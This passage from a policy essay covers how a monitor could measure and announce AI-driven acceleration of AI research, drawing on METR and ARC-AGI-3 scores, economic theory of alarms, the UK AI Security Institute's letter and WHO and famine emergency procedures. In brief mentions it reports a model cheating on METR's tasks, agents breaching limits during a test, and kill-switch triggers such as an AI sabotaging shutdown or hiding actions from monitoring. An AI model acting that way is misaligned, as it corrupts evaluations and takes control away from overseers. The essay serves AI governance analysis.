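| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
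| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it without data on several of the longest tasks, and The Decoder notes that only five of the test's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR instead used other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

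On a logarithmic scale, the interval around 71 hours is a little over three times as wide as the one around 11.3 hours, which makes the 71-hour estimate roughly a tenth as precise. If developers' private evidence were as good as METR's standard estimate and the public saw only the 71-hour figure, the private evidence would be more than ten times as precise as the public evidence, exceeding Svensson's ratio of eight. But neither interval accounts for the choice of scoring rule, which changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

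OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, caused a similar problem in September. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives Astra's best score as 62.7 percent with one harness (the software through which a model takes a test) and 99.9 percent with another. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

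Both scores are legitimate. The standard harness tests models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other score shows what a model can do with memory features its developer built for it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that such features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

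The trouble began when many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, even though Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had itself published this comparison without saying that the harnesses differed. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent. That is still an eightfold gain, but the mixed comparison made it look almost thirteenfold.

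On the general index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis was using at launch, however, Astra scored 61, no higher than the model it replaced, according to TNW. A developer might have concluded from the 99.9 percent alone that a rival had pulled far ahead and that it had to race harder, or from the general index alone that progress had stalled.

### How to publish a headline figure

A monitor should publish a range with every estimate, so that readers can see how much weight the estimate deserves. "Between 5 and 40 hours, with a best estimate of 11" is short enough for a headline. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), published on launch day, gives both of Astra's results in its title.

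It is harder to tie a decision to a range than to a single number. If developers had agreed to act at 10 hours, Sol's best estimate would have passed that threshold, but the lower end of its range would not have. Waiting for the lower end to pass causes fewer false alarms but more delay, so the agreement has to specify which value counts before anyone sees the result.

Several measures together are more reliable than one if their errors are largely unrelated. But publishing them side by side lets each developer cite the figure it prefers. A developer that wants to race can cite 11 hours while one that wants to slow down cites 270 hours, and neither knows which figure the others take seriously. To support joint action, the monitor should name one main measure in advance, or a formula that combines several, and publish the rest as checks.

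The scoring rule also has to be public before the test. METR's standard rule already counted cheating as failure, so the figure of 11.3 hours was better justified than the other two. A complete rule would also specify the harness and how much computing effort the model may use. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 percent at low effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort.

Companies should say when they revise a published figure. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five metrics had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI doesn't assume bad faith, but he suggested that companies should have to explain such changes.

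A rule can't cover everything a model might do, so it should also define when the monitor must declare that there is no usable reading. Developers would have to decide beforehand what to do in that case, because a test that has become too easy for a model, or that the model has learned to cheat on, is not evidence of safety.

Requiring a second test before anyone acts would prevent many false alarms. Suppose a test wrongly reports dangerous acceleration 10 percent of the time when there is none, and detects it 80 percent of the time when it is real. If two independent tests must both report acceleration, false alarms fall to 1 percent, but detection falls to 64 percent. Averaging the two results would lose less information than requiring both to be alarming. The second test should use a different method. In Sol's case, running the same test again would only have repeated the dispute over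 how to count its cheating.

Official statisticians face the same choice between speed and accuracy. Morris and Shin mention that Australia began to report its trade balance quarterly instead of monthly because errors in the monthly figures were unsettling financial markets. In Britain, critics blamed flawed earnings data for unjustifiably tight credit in 1998. But at the pace METR found at Anthropic, a quarter would be a long time to wait. A monitor could save time by starting the second test before it publishes the result of the first.

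Economists have also proposed sharing public information with fewer people. Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, find that authorities should always give the most precise information they have, but under certain conditions not to everyone. According to an article on the economics site VoxEU, full publicity is best when the public information is sufficiently more precise than private evidence, while imprecise information may do more good if only some people get it. Limiting the audience could calm a financial market, but in a joint slowdown it would bring back the participants' doubt about what the others know.

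Publishing a headline indicator can also make the evidence for the next one less informative. Morris and Shin point out that people who rely on public information have less reason to gather their own. Morris and colleagues add that the better a central bank is at shaping the market's beliefs, the more those beliefs reflect the bank's own views when it consults the market for guidance. If a monitor surveys AI researchers shortly after announcing that progress has doubled, their answers will partly repeat its own estimate. It should therefore collect developers' estimates before it publishes its own.

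## How a monitor should word and time its assessments

A monitor with a sound measure of acceleration still has to decide what to announce. It could publish every figure, give a one-word verdict, or stay silent until the danger passes some level. Information design, a branch of economics, studies this choice. It assumes the monitor commits in advance to a rule for what it will announce in each situation, and that the audience knows the rule.

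### The least accurate alarm that still works

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) used the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case for a judge. The same numbers can be applied to a monitor. Suppose that AI-driven acceleration is dangerous with probability 0.3, and that governments will act only if they think the probability is at least 0.5. The monitor can find out whether the acceleration is dangerous, but it wants governments to act either way.

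If the monitor always reveals the truth, governments act 30 percent of the time. If it sounds the alarm every time, the alarm carries no information and governments never act. The monitor gets governments to act most often by always sounding the alarm when there is danger and sounding it with probability 3/7 when there is none. Genuine alarms occur 30 percent of the time, and so do false ones (0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3). Governments that hear an alarm therefore put the probability of danger at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5, which is just enough for them to act. They act 60 percent of the time, twice as often as they would if they knew the truth.

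Half of these alarms are false, and the monitor leaves the governments no better off. At a probability of exactly 0.5, they are indifferent between acting and waiting. When there is no alarm, they wait, as they would without a monitor.

The rule also fails if a government is slightly more sceptical. One that starts at 25 percent instead of 30 reaches only 44 percent after an alarm, so it ignores the alarm. A joint slowdown needs several parties with different starting beliefs, and the monitor has to convince the most sceptical of those it can't do without. Its alarm therefore has to be more accurate the more parties it needs. If the most sceptical of them starts at 10 percent, the monitor can sound the alarm in at most 11 percent of safe situations (0.1/0.9).

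All this depends on whether the monitor can commit in advance to how it will report its findings. A monitor that wants a slowdown even when it has found no danger has an incentive to sound the alarm every time, and an audience that expects this will ignore its warnings.

### Why a coarse verdict can beat a detailed report

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, only the monitor gains from hiding part of the truth, but when several parties have to act together, they can also gain from the monitor doing so.

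Suppose that θ is equally likely to be −0.4, 0.3 or 0.8, and that a slowdown succeeds only if both developers slow. Each treats its rival as equally likely to slow or race, so it slows only if it expects θ to be at least 0.5 on average. If the monitor publishes the exact figure, the developers slow at 0.8 but race at 0.3, even though both would gain from a joint slowdown in either case. Now suppose the monitor truthfully announces only whether a joint slowdown is worthwhile. A positive verdict means that θ is 0.3 or 0.8, which averages 0.55, so the developers slow in both cases. Their average gain rises from 0.27 to 0.37.

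The monitor has to publish only the verdict, without the number, even when the number is frightening. If it published the number whenever θ was 0.8, developers would realise that a verdict without a number meant θ was 0.3, and they would race. Even when the monitor withholds the number, a developer whose own evidence puts the chance that θ is 0.8 below 40 percent will race, because its average estimate of θ is then under 0.5.

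Economists have mostly studied this for bank runs and currency attacks, where the authorities want to stop people from acting. In *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games* (2016), Goldstein and Huang consider a policymaker who commits to sound an alarm whenever the underlying facts are worse than some cutoff. If there is no alarm, even a trader with bad private evidence knows that the worst cases are ruled out and that everyone else knows it too. If the cutoff is high enough, nobody attacks when there is no alarm.

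Inostroza and Pavan, in *Adversarial Coordination and Public Information Design*, allow any rule for public announcements and assume that people will coordinate on the outcome the policymaker likes least whenever they can. The best rule removes strategic uncertainty by making everyone do the same thing, but leaves them unsure about the facts. A simple pass-or-fail test achieves this under conditions the paper identifies. Under other conditions, the best rule would pass some weak banks and fail some stronger ones, which would be hard for a regulator to defend in public.

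The timing of assessments can also help prevent panics. In *Diffusing Coordination Risk* (2020), Basak and Zhou study lenders who decide at different dates whether to withdraw their money, while public tests show whether the borrower has survived so far. If the tests are frequent enough, nobody withdraws, whatever their private evidence. Their *Panics and Early Warnings* examines a policymaker who commits to warn people promptly of a coming disaster, so that they don't need to pull out as a precaution.

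Developers could also slow down in stages. When five developers must all slow at once, each does so only once θ reaches 0.8. Suppose they instead decide one at a time and a monitor confirms each decision. Once four have slowed, the fifth will follow at any θ above 0, because its own decision completes the quorum. The others can foresee this, so if all five know θ, they all slow whenever it is above 0. With private evidence, the first developer still runs some risk that a later one will see less danger and refuse. It also falls behind while it waits, so the stages would have to be short. The monitor must also be required to report any refusal. If it might conceal one to keep the process going, developers would have little reason to trust its earlier confirmations.

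### The bank stress tests of 2009

Amodei suggests bank supervision as a model for evaluators inside AI companies, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*. The best-known case of supervisors using a public verdict to coordinate people is US regulators' 2009 stress test. At the time, investors didn't know which large banks could survive a deeper recession, and a bank's survival depended partly on whether other investors kept funding it.

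In February the regulators announced that they would test the 19 largest banks against the same bad scenario. The Treasury promised to provide capital to any bank that fell short and couldn't raise it privately. On 7 May the regulators reported that nine banks had enough capital and that the other ten needed about $75 billion more in total. Nine of those ten raised what they needed without new money from the Treasury. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, later called the test a turning point in the crisis.

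This only partly supports coarse verdicts, because the regulators also published each bank's estimated losses and shortfall. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much, so the details mattered. Share prices had also begun to recover in March, and the Treasury's promise may have reassured investors as much as the results did.

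Europe's 2011 bank stress test is a warning against issuing verdicts that people can't trust. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed it in July and needed a government rescue in October. People have little reason to believe a pass from a monitor that passes everyone or has no plan for those that fail.

### What false alarms do to trust

About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and researchers disagree about how much harm this does. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that, for tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that, among 4,162 people surveyed in the southeastern United States, a county's false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people reported taking protective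 action. Casualties are stronger evidence than people's accounts of their own behaviour, although regions with many false alarms may differ in other ways.

AI developers would probably be less tolerant of false alarms than people who get tornado warnings. Sheltering takes less than an hour, but a developer that slows down for a false alarm may lose months of progress.

Giving a probability with the warning may help. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had people decide whether to salt a town's roads against frost. Slightly reducing false alarms made little difference, but adding the probability of frost made people follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

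People could learn little from the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States used from 2002 to 2011. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle of five colours, and officials seldom told the public what evidence had prompted a change or what to do about it. The replacement system dropped the colours and gave each alert an end date.

Choosing an announcement for its effect also raises an ethical objection. A monitor that sounds an alarm when it knows there is no danger misleads people, even if it has published its rule, because most people who hear the alarm on the news will never read the rule. A coarse but true verdict is easier to defend. In the example with two developers, both would agree to the rule beforehand, since it leaves each better off on average. The monitor could also publish the full figures after the decision. But if it secretly biased the verdict towards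 a slowdown, it would be deciding for everyone how much risk is acceptable, and the first leak would discredit its later warnings.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, issued its own warning in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. Burnham asked the institute to make the letter public, and his office released it the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Their main conclusion was heavily hedged: "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control"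 it, as Self (2026) quotes them in *Burnham: AI is nearing a ‘dangerous tipping point’*. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way.

According to Inc. Russia, the letter says that the average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. The same article lists the letter's caveats: shortages of computing power or training data, or AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress, and many of the figures come from the developers themselves. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day, also says that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

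The hedging was honest, but it made the warning hard to act on. "Could" is accurate whether the probability is 5 percent or 60 percent. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Two developers could likewise both accept the institute's letter but draw opposite conclusions about whether to slow down, and neither would know how the other had read it.

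Burnham read the hedged sentence aloud to a committee of MPs, as The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But he also said that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", and that phrase made the headlines. The press release from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), repeats the phrase but leaves out "highly uncertain".

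Press reports treated the hedge inconsistently. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* kept the words "highly uncertain" but applied them to the pace of progress. The Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, softened them to "though is not certain". ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* dropped the hedge. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, in *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026), reported that recursive self-improvement had sped up sharply, when Burnham had said only that the prospect of it had come closer.

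The order of publication was unhelpful because people could read about the warning for 26 minutes before they could read the letter itself. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) appeared at 2:58 p.m., the press release followed at 3:14, and the AI Security Institute's letter (2026) went online at 3:24.

The letter did reach Burnham, its main reader. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It's hard to tell how much of this was due to the letter, because a cyberattack that the government believes involved AI had just hit its welfare department. Tom Ough, a writer quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks it took both the letter and the attack to get Burnham "truly exercised"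 about AI.

The letter gave developers less information they could use to coordinate. The institute had not published a rule for when it would write such a letter, so its earlier silence didn't mean that things were safe. It also didn't name a level of acceleration at which anyone should slow down. The institute is part of a government department, and this warning became public because the prime minister asked for it. A monitor in that position can't credibly promise to publish its findings whether or not ministers like them.

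### A checklist for the monitor

A monitor that wants its assessments to support joint action should settle five things before it has any result to announce.

1. Verdict levels. Three would be enough: no slowdown needed, a joint slowdown worthwhile, and danger so great that each developer should slow even if the others race. These correspond to θ below 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1. Each verdict should include a probability in the same sentence, such as "We think there is a 60 percent chance that a joint slowdown is now worthwhile", so that a reporter can't easily quote one without the other.

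2. The evidence rule. Besides its measures and scoring rules, the monitor should publish how likely a verdict must be before it announces it, and who decides in a dispute. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration shows why a written definition isn't enough. In the documents for its share sale, the company stated in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, whereas she thought it had already done so.

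3. The schedule. Verdicts should come out on fixed dates, including when nothing has changed, so that nobody can read a motive into the timing. The institute could add one to its existing *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which the AI Security Institute already tracks how well AI does simplified research tasks. The monitor also needs a rule for emergency verdicts between those dates, because waiting for the next one could use up most of the warning time.

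4. Who hears first. Developers need to check a draft for factual errors and trade secrets, but they shouldn't be able to bargain over the verdict. In 2009 the regulators showed banks their preliminary results, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they reduced some shortfalls after the banks objected. The monitor should then release the verdict and the full document to everyone at the same moment, ministers included. Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers its figures a day early in 2017.

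5. How an alarm ends. Each alarm should have an expiry date, by which the monitor must apply the evidence rule again and publish the result. An alarm at 60 percent will turn out to be false four times in ten even if the monitor does its job perfectly, so it should be able to withdraw one without having to admit a mistake. But if new evidence is missing or unusable on that date, the alarm should stay in force for a short, fixed period, because otherwise a developer could end it by withholding data.

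## Formal emergency declarations and what they would need for AI

Nobody had agreed in advance what a letter like the AI Security Institute's would mean or what should follow from it. A formal emergency declaration solves both problems. A body with recognised authority announces on a particular day that a situation meets published criteria, and any party that has promised to act in that case must then do so or openly break its promise. Developers can't dispute that a declaration took place, though they can argue for years about evidence of AI-driven acceleration.

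The World Health Organization (WHO) has the longest record of such declarations. It declared seven international health emergencies between 2009 and 2022, and at least two more since.

### How the WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, set out the procedure. First, the government of the country where an outbreak occurs must ask four questions. Does the outbreak seriously harm public health? Is it unusual or unexpected? Could it easily spread to other countries? Are other countries likely to restrict travel or trade because of it? If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. *Global Public Health Security* adds that a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox, requires notification whatever the answers.

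A government may prefer to keep quiet, so the WHO can also use reports from other sources and ask the government to respond within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO should tell other countries what it knows.

The WHO's director-general then decides whether the event is an emergency. To qualify, the event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The director-general consults the affected government and an emergency committee of outside experts. Under the amended rules, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces, the committee should include at least one expert nominated by an affected country. That country can present its case but can't postpone the meeting. The committee only advises,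 and the director-general must send its views to all countries along with the decision.

After a declaration, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at borders. They aren't binding, and they expire after three months unless the director-general renews them. The emergency itself has no expiry date and lasts until the director-general, again with the committee's advice, finds that the event no longer fits the definition. The polio emergency that began in May 2014 was still in force more than ten years later.

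### Late and disputed decisions

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO's emergency committee didn't meet until 6 August. The WHO declared an emergency two days later, after nearly 1,000 people had died. Internal emails that the Associated Press later obtained show that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried about angering the affected countries and hurting their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people, though nobody can say how many an earlier declaration would have saved.

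*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* argues that the criteria were partly to blame. They gave too much weight to the number of cases and too little to whether a country needed outside help, so the WHO could miss a threat until it was already an epidemic.

Jee (2020), one of the emergency committee's 15 members, describes its meetings in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*. The committee first met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and divided almost evenly over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. In its statement, it complained of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice, and the WHO waited. On 30 January, after more cases had appeared outside China, the committee recommended a declaration and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made one the same day. The criteria mention only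 a risk of international spread, so the committee didn't need to wait for more countries to report cases. Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) likewise argues that the WHO and its advisers failed to interpret and apply the rules properly.

The lost week mattered less than what governments did next. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic response in 2021 called February 2020 a "lost month" because many countries waited to see what would happen. Many took strong measures only after Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, although the word had no legal effect under the regulations.

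The director-general and the committee disagreed over mpox. The committee advised against a declaration on 23 June 2022 and was still divided on 21 July, with nine members against and six in favour. Tedros declared an emergency anyway two days later. He declared a second mpox emergency on 14 August 2024, one day after the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention had declared its own. *From PHEIC to PHECs* welcomes this continental mechanism as a way for Africa to act without waiting for the WHO. A second authority is useful when the first is slow, but if one declared an AI emergency and the other declined to, each developer would again have to guess which one its rivals believed.

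### Did committees and countries follow the rules?

Hemmat and colleagues (2025) read 101 statements by emergency committees from April 2009 to November 2023 for *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* They found that committees had applied the criteria inconsistently:

| Outbreak | What the committee noted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 flu, April 2009 | Important information was missing | Emergency at the first meeting |
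| MERS, 2013–2015 | Spread between people not established, cases mostly in healthcare settings | No emergency |
| Ebola in Congo, June 2019 | Cases had reached Uganda, very high risk to the region | No emergency until July, after a case in the city of Goma |
| COVID-19, 23 January 2020 | The virus was spreading between people | No emergency until 30 January |

In July 2019 the Ebola committee also said that a declaration would make the world "take notice", which isn't one of the criteria. Hemmat and colleagues cite an earlier review in which Mullen and colleagues examined 66 statements and found that committees often failed to explain which criteria an outbreak met. Committee statements have grown from an average of 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 since, and the mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria in detail.

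These studies can't show why committees decided as they did, because a public statement may leave out the real reasons. Committees can also have good reason to treat similar outbreaks differently. Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026), in *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, compare two outbreaks in May 2026. The WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in Congo and Uganda when it had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. It didn't declare one for a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, although the early death rates were similar, at 33 and 27 percent. Hantavirus seldom spreads between people, while Ebola can grow into a regional epidemic. An AI emergency declaration would likewise have to depend on where acceleration is heading, because its purpose is to prompt action before the harm occurs.

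Countries often ignored the WHO's recommendations. On 30 January 2020 the WHO advised against restricting travel or trade. According to *Global coordination on cross-border travel and trade measures crucial to COVID-19 response*, 194 countries then adopted some kind of cross-border measure. This was partly because governments imitated one another, but the recommendations were also part of the problem. *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (Worsnop and colleagues, 2023) compared the advice given in different emergencies and, according to Hemmat and colleagues' summary, found that it was often difficult to interpret.

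The declaration may still have achieved something. The advice on travel was controversial, and countries had their own reasons to follow other recommendations that WHO (2020) lists, such as finding cases early and tracing their contacts. But developers who followed a recommendation to slow AI development would each give up an advantage partly for the benefit of others, so they would probably respond more as countries did to the travel advice than as they did to the advice on contact tracing.

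### A second level of alarm

In June 2024, countries agreed to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", to the regulations. The amendment took effect on 19 September 2025. A pandemic emergency is an international emergency that is caused by a communicable disease and meets four further conditions. The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding what their health systems can handle, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. The situation must also require rapid international action that involves the whole of government and society. A high risk is enough to meet any of the first three conditions, so the director-general can act before the damage occurs.

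The new level wouldn't have helped the committee that met on 23 January 2020. Members who thought an ordinary emergency was too strong needed a lower level, but countries rejected a proposal to add one, called an "early action alert". Eleven countries, including the United States, also rejected the 2024 amendments as a whole, although seven did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first.

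To see why the lower level matters, suppose a committee can declare only a full AI emergency, which starts a slowdown. In this invented example, the slowdown has a value of 9 if the danger is real and −6 if it isn't. If *p* is the probability of danger, the expected value is 9*p* − 6(1 − *p*), so the committee should declare an emergency once *p* exceeds 40 percent.

Now suppose that the committee can also issue an alert, which only starts inspections. An alert is worth 4 if the danger is real and -1 if it isn't. Issuing one is then better than doing nothing when the probability of danger is above 20 percent, and declaring a full emergency is better still only above 50 percent. At 30 percent, a committee that would have stayed silent can now issue an alert. But at 45 percent it will issue an alert where it would previously have declared an emergency, so adding a lower level also makes full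 emergencies rarer.

### Famine classification

Famine experts use numbers where the WHO uses broad questions. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), run by UN agencies, aid organisations and other partners, divides food crises into five phases. An area is in famine, the worst phase, when three things are true:

- At least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30 percent of young children are acutely malnourished, judging by their weight for their height.
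- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

Analysts working on the country make the first assessment, and an independent Famine Review Committee checks any finding of famine. The IPC leaves the formal declaration to governments and the UN, and no country has to do anything as a result.

Fixed thresholds make it harder for officials to change the standard to suit the case. But a threshold based on deaths can only be met after people have died. About 258,000 people died in Somalia's famine of 2010–2012, according to a later study, and aid organisations estimate that about half of them died before the UN declared a famine in July 2011. A threshold for AI that counted deaths or economic damage would have the same weakness.

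Governments can also keep outsiders from collecting the data. In June 2021 an IPC analysis found that about 350,000 people in and around Ethiopia's Tigray region were in the worst phase. The government rejected the finding, and fighting and restrictions on access prevented the surveys that might have confirmed a famine. Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, but the Famine Review Committee still reported famine in five areas of the country shortly afterward.

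The IPC has a rule for incomplete data. If clear evidence shows that two of the three thresholds have been crossed, analysts may infer the third from other information and report a famine "with reasonable evidence" instead of "solid evidence". The committee used this rule in August 2025 to confirm famine in Gaza Governorate, where deaths were hard to count. Israel rejected the conclusion and could criticise it for relying on incomplete data. But without such a rule, whoever controls access can prevent a finding by stopping the survey. An AI panel would need a similar rule for redacted records.

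### Who could declare an AI emergency now?

The closest proposal in the United States is the AI Kill Switch Act. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced it on 23 July. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful AI systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. As of 26 November, the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day.

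Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that would allow an order. They include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. Any order would have to be proportionate, so the secretary might first limit a system's computing power or disable one capability. Officials could then check compliance through audits and inspections.

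AI-driven acceleration isn't on that list. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to outside users, and only incidents that happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the July breach by OpenAI's agents, which prompted the bill, began during a test of an unreleased model. A company could use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the bill wouldn't apply.

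The British government can make emergency regulations under a 2004 law if a situation threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. These regulations lapse after 30 days. TIME reports that a London think tank considers existing powers inadequate for AI disasters and wants officials to be able to compel companies to share information and restrict public access to their models. A proposed amendment would let the government shut down data centres. According to TechRound, operators would hold emergency exercises, get notice where possible, and could challenge an order in the High Court.

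The European Union has the strongest powers already in law. Under its AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission to a model that may pose a risk across the EU. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer that refuses. But these powers cover models on the EU market, so they probably wouldn't apply to a model that an American company used only for its own research.

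The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI has a mandate to assess evidence without prescribing policy. The Security Council, by contrast, can impose binding measures when it finds a threat to international peace and security. It called the Ebola outbreak such a threat in September 2014. The United States and China can each veto a resolution.

Other proposals are mostly about preparing for a disaster. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) argues that the US government may need information and legal powers before an emergency begins. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends response plans for systems that escape human control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of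 dollars of damage. These plans would be useful, but a government could adopt all of them and still have no procedure for deciding whether development had become too fast.

### Design choices

The health and famine systems suggest what such a procedure would have to settle. The last column gives one possible design.

| Choice | Health emergencies | Famine | AI emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares? | The WHO's director-general, after expert advice | Governments or the UN, after analysts and a review committee | A panel of experts that the United States, China and other governments nominate |
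| On which criterion? | Three broad questions | Three numerical thresholds | Measured acceleration, and the panel's probability that a joint slowdown is worthwhile |
| What evidence can it get? | Governments must notify, and the WHO can use other reports | Surveys, with a rule for one missing measure | Developers' records, inspections and reports from employees, with a rule for missing data |
| What follows automatically? | Non-binding recommendations | Nothing | Inspections after an alert, and an agreed slowdown after an emergency |
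| How does it end? | The director-general ends it, with no fixed date | A new analysis replaces the old one | It expires after 90 days unless the panel renews it |
| How does it avoid a yes-or-no trap? | A higher level since 2025, but no lower one | Five phases | An alert below the emergency level |
| How does it avoid political capture? | Published committee views | An independent review committee | Published votes and reasons, fixed terms, several funders and no single veto |

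The voting rule has a large effect on how often a panel recognises a real emergency. Suppose that nine members each recognise one 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority will then recognise it 90 percent of the time, but all nine will do so only 4 percent of the time. Members would share some mistakes, which would make a majority less reliable and unanimity more common, but a panel that needed everyone's consent would still miss most real emergencies.

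An expiry date matters most if the declaration gives someone power. US presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. If an AI emergency lasts until someone decides to end it, the officials who gained powers from it can keep them by doing nothing. Requiring a vote to continue it would make them explain why the danger remains. Withholding data shouldn't be enough to end the emergency, just as it shouldn't be enough to end a monitor's alarm.

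Independent experts also need funding that doesn't depend on one government. In December 2024 FEWS NET, a famine monitor funded by the United States, withdrew a warning about northern Gaza after the US ambassador to Israel publicly criticised it. Having several funders with long-term commitments would make such pressure less effective.

### The case against declaring an AI emergency

A declaration meant to slow AI development could speed it up. Developers who expect it to bring limits would have a reason to train as much as possible beforehand. The United States squeezed 37 nuclear tests and safety experiments into the seven weeks before its testing moratorium began on 31 October 1958. An alert level could make this worse by warning developers that limits were close. Governments could weaken the incentive by basing any limit on what each developer was doing several months earlier, so that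 a last-minute expansion would not raise its limit. A declaration would also confirm that AI can greatly accelerate AI research, which might persuade governments that had stayed out of the AI race to join it.

An emergency declaration could also discourage disclosure. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A developer whose records might trigger an emergency would have a similar reason to withhold them, especially if the limits applied only to that developer. This is a strong argument for applying any limits to all developers at once, whoever supplied the evidence.

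Officials may misuse emergency powers or rely on them too much. *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the US bill is more likely to cause new problems than to stop a real emergency. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the official standard and then stop trying to do better. DW notes that the bill would depend on private companies cooperating, and that an advanced model might learn to get around a kill switch. Thierer's point about the baseline also applies when a panel hasn't declared an emergency, since developers may use that as an excuse to carry on.

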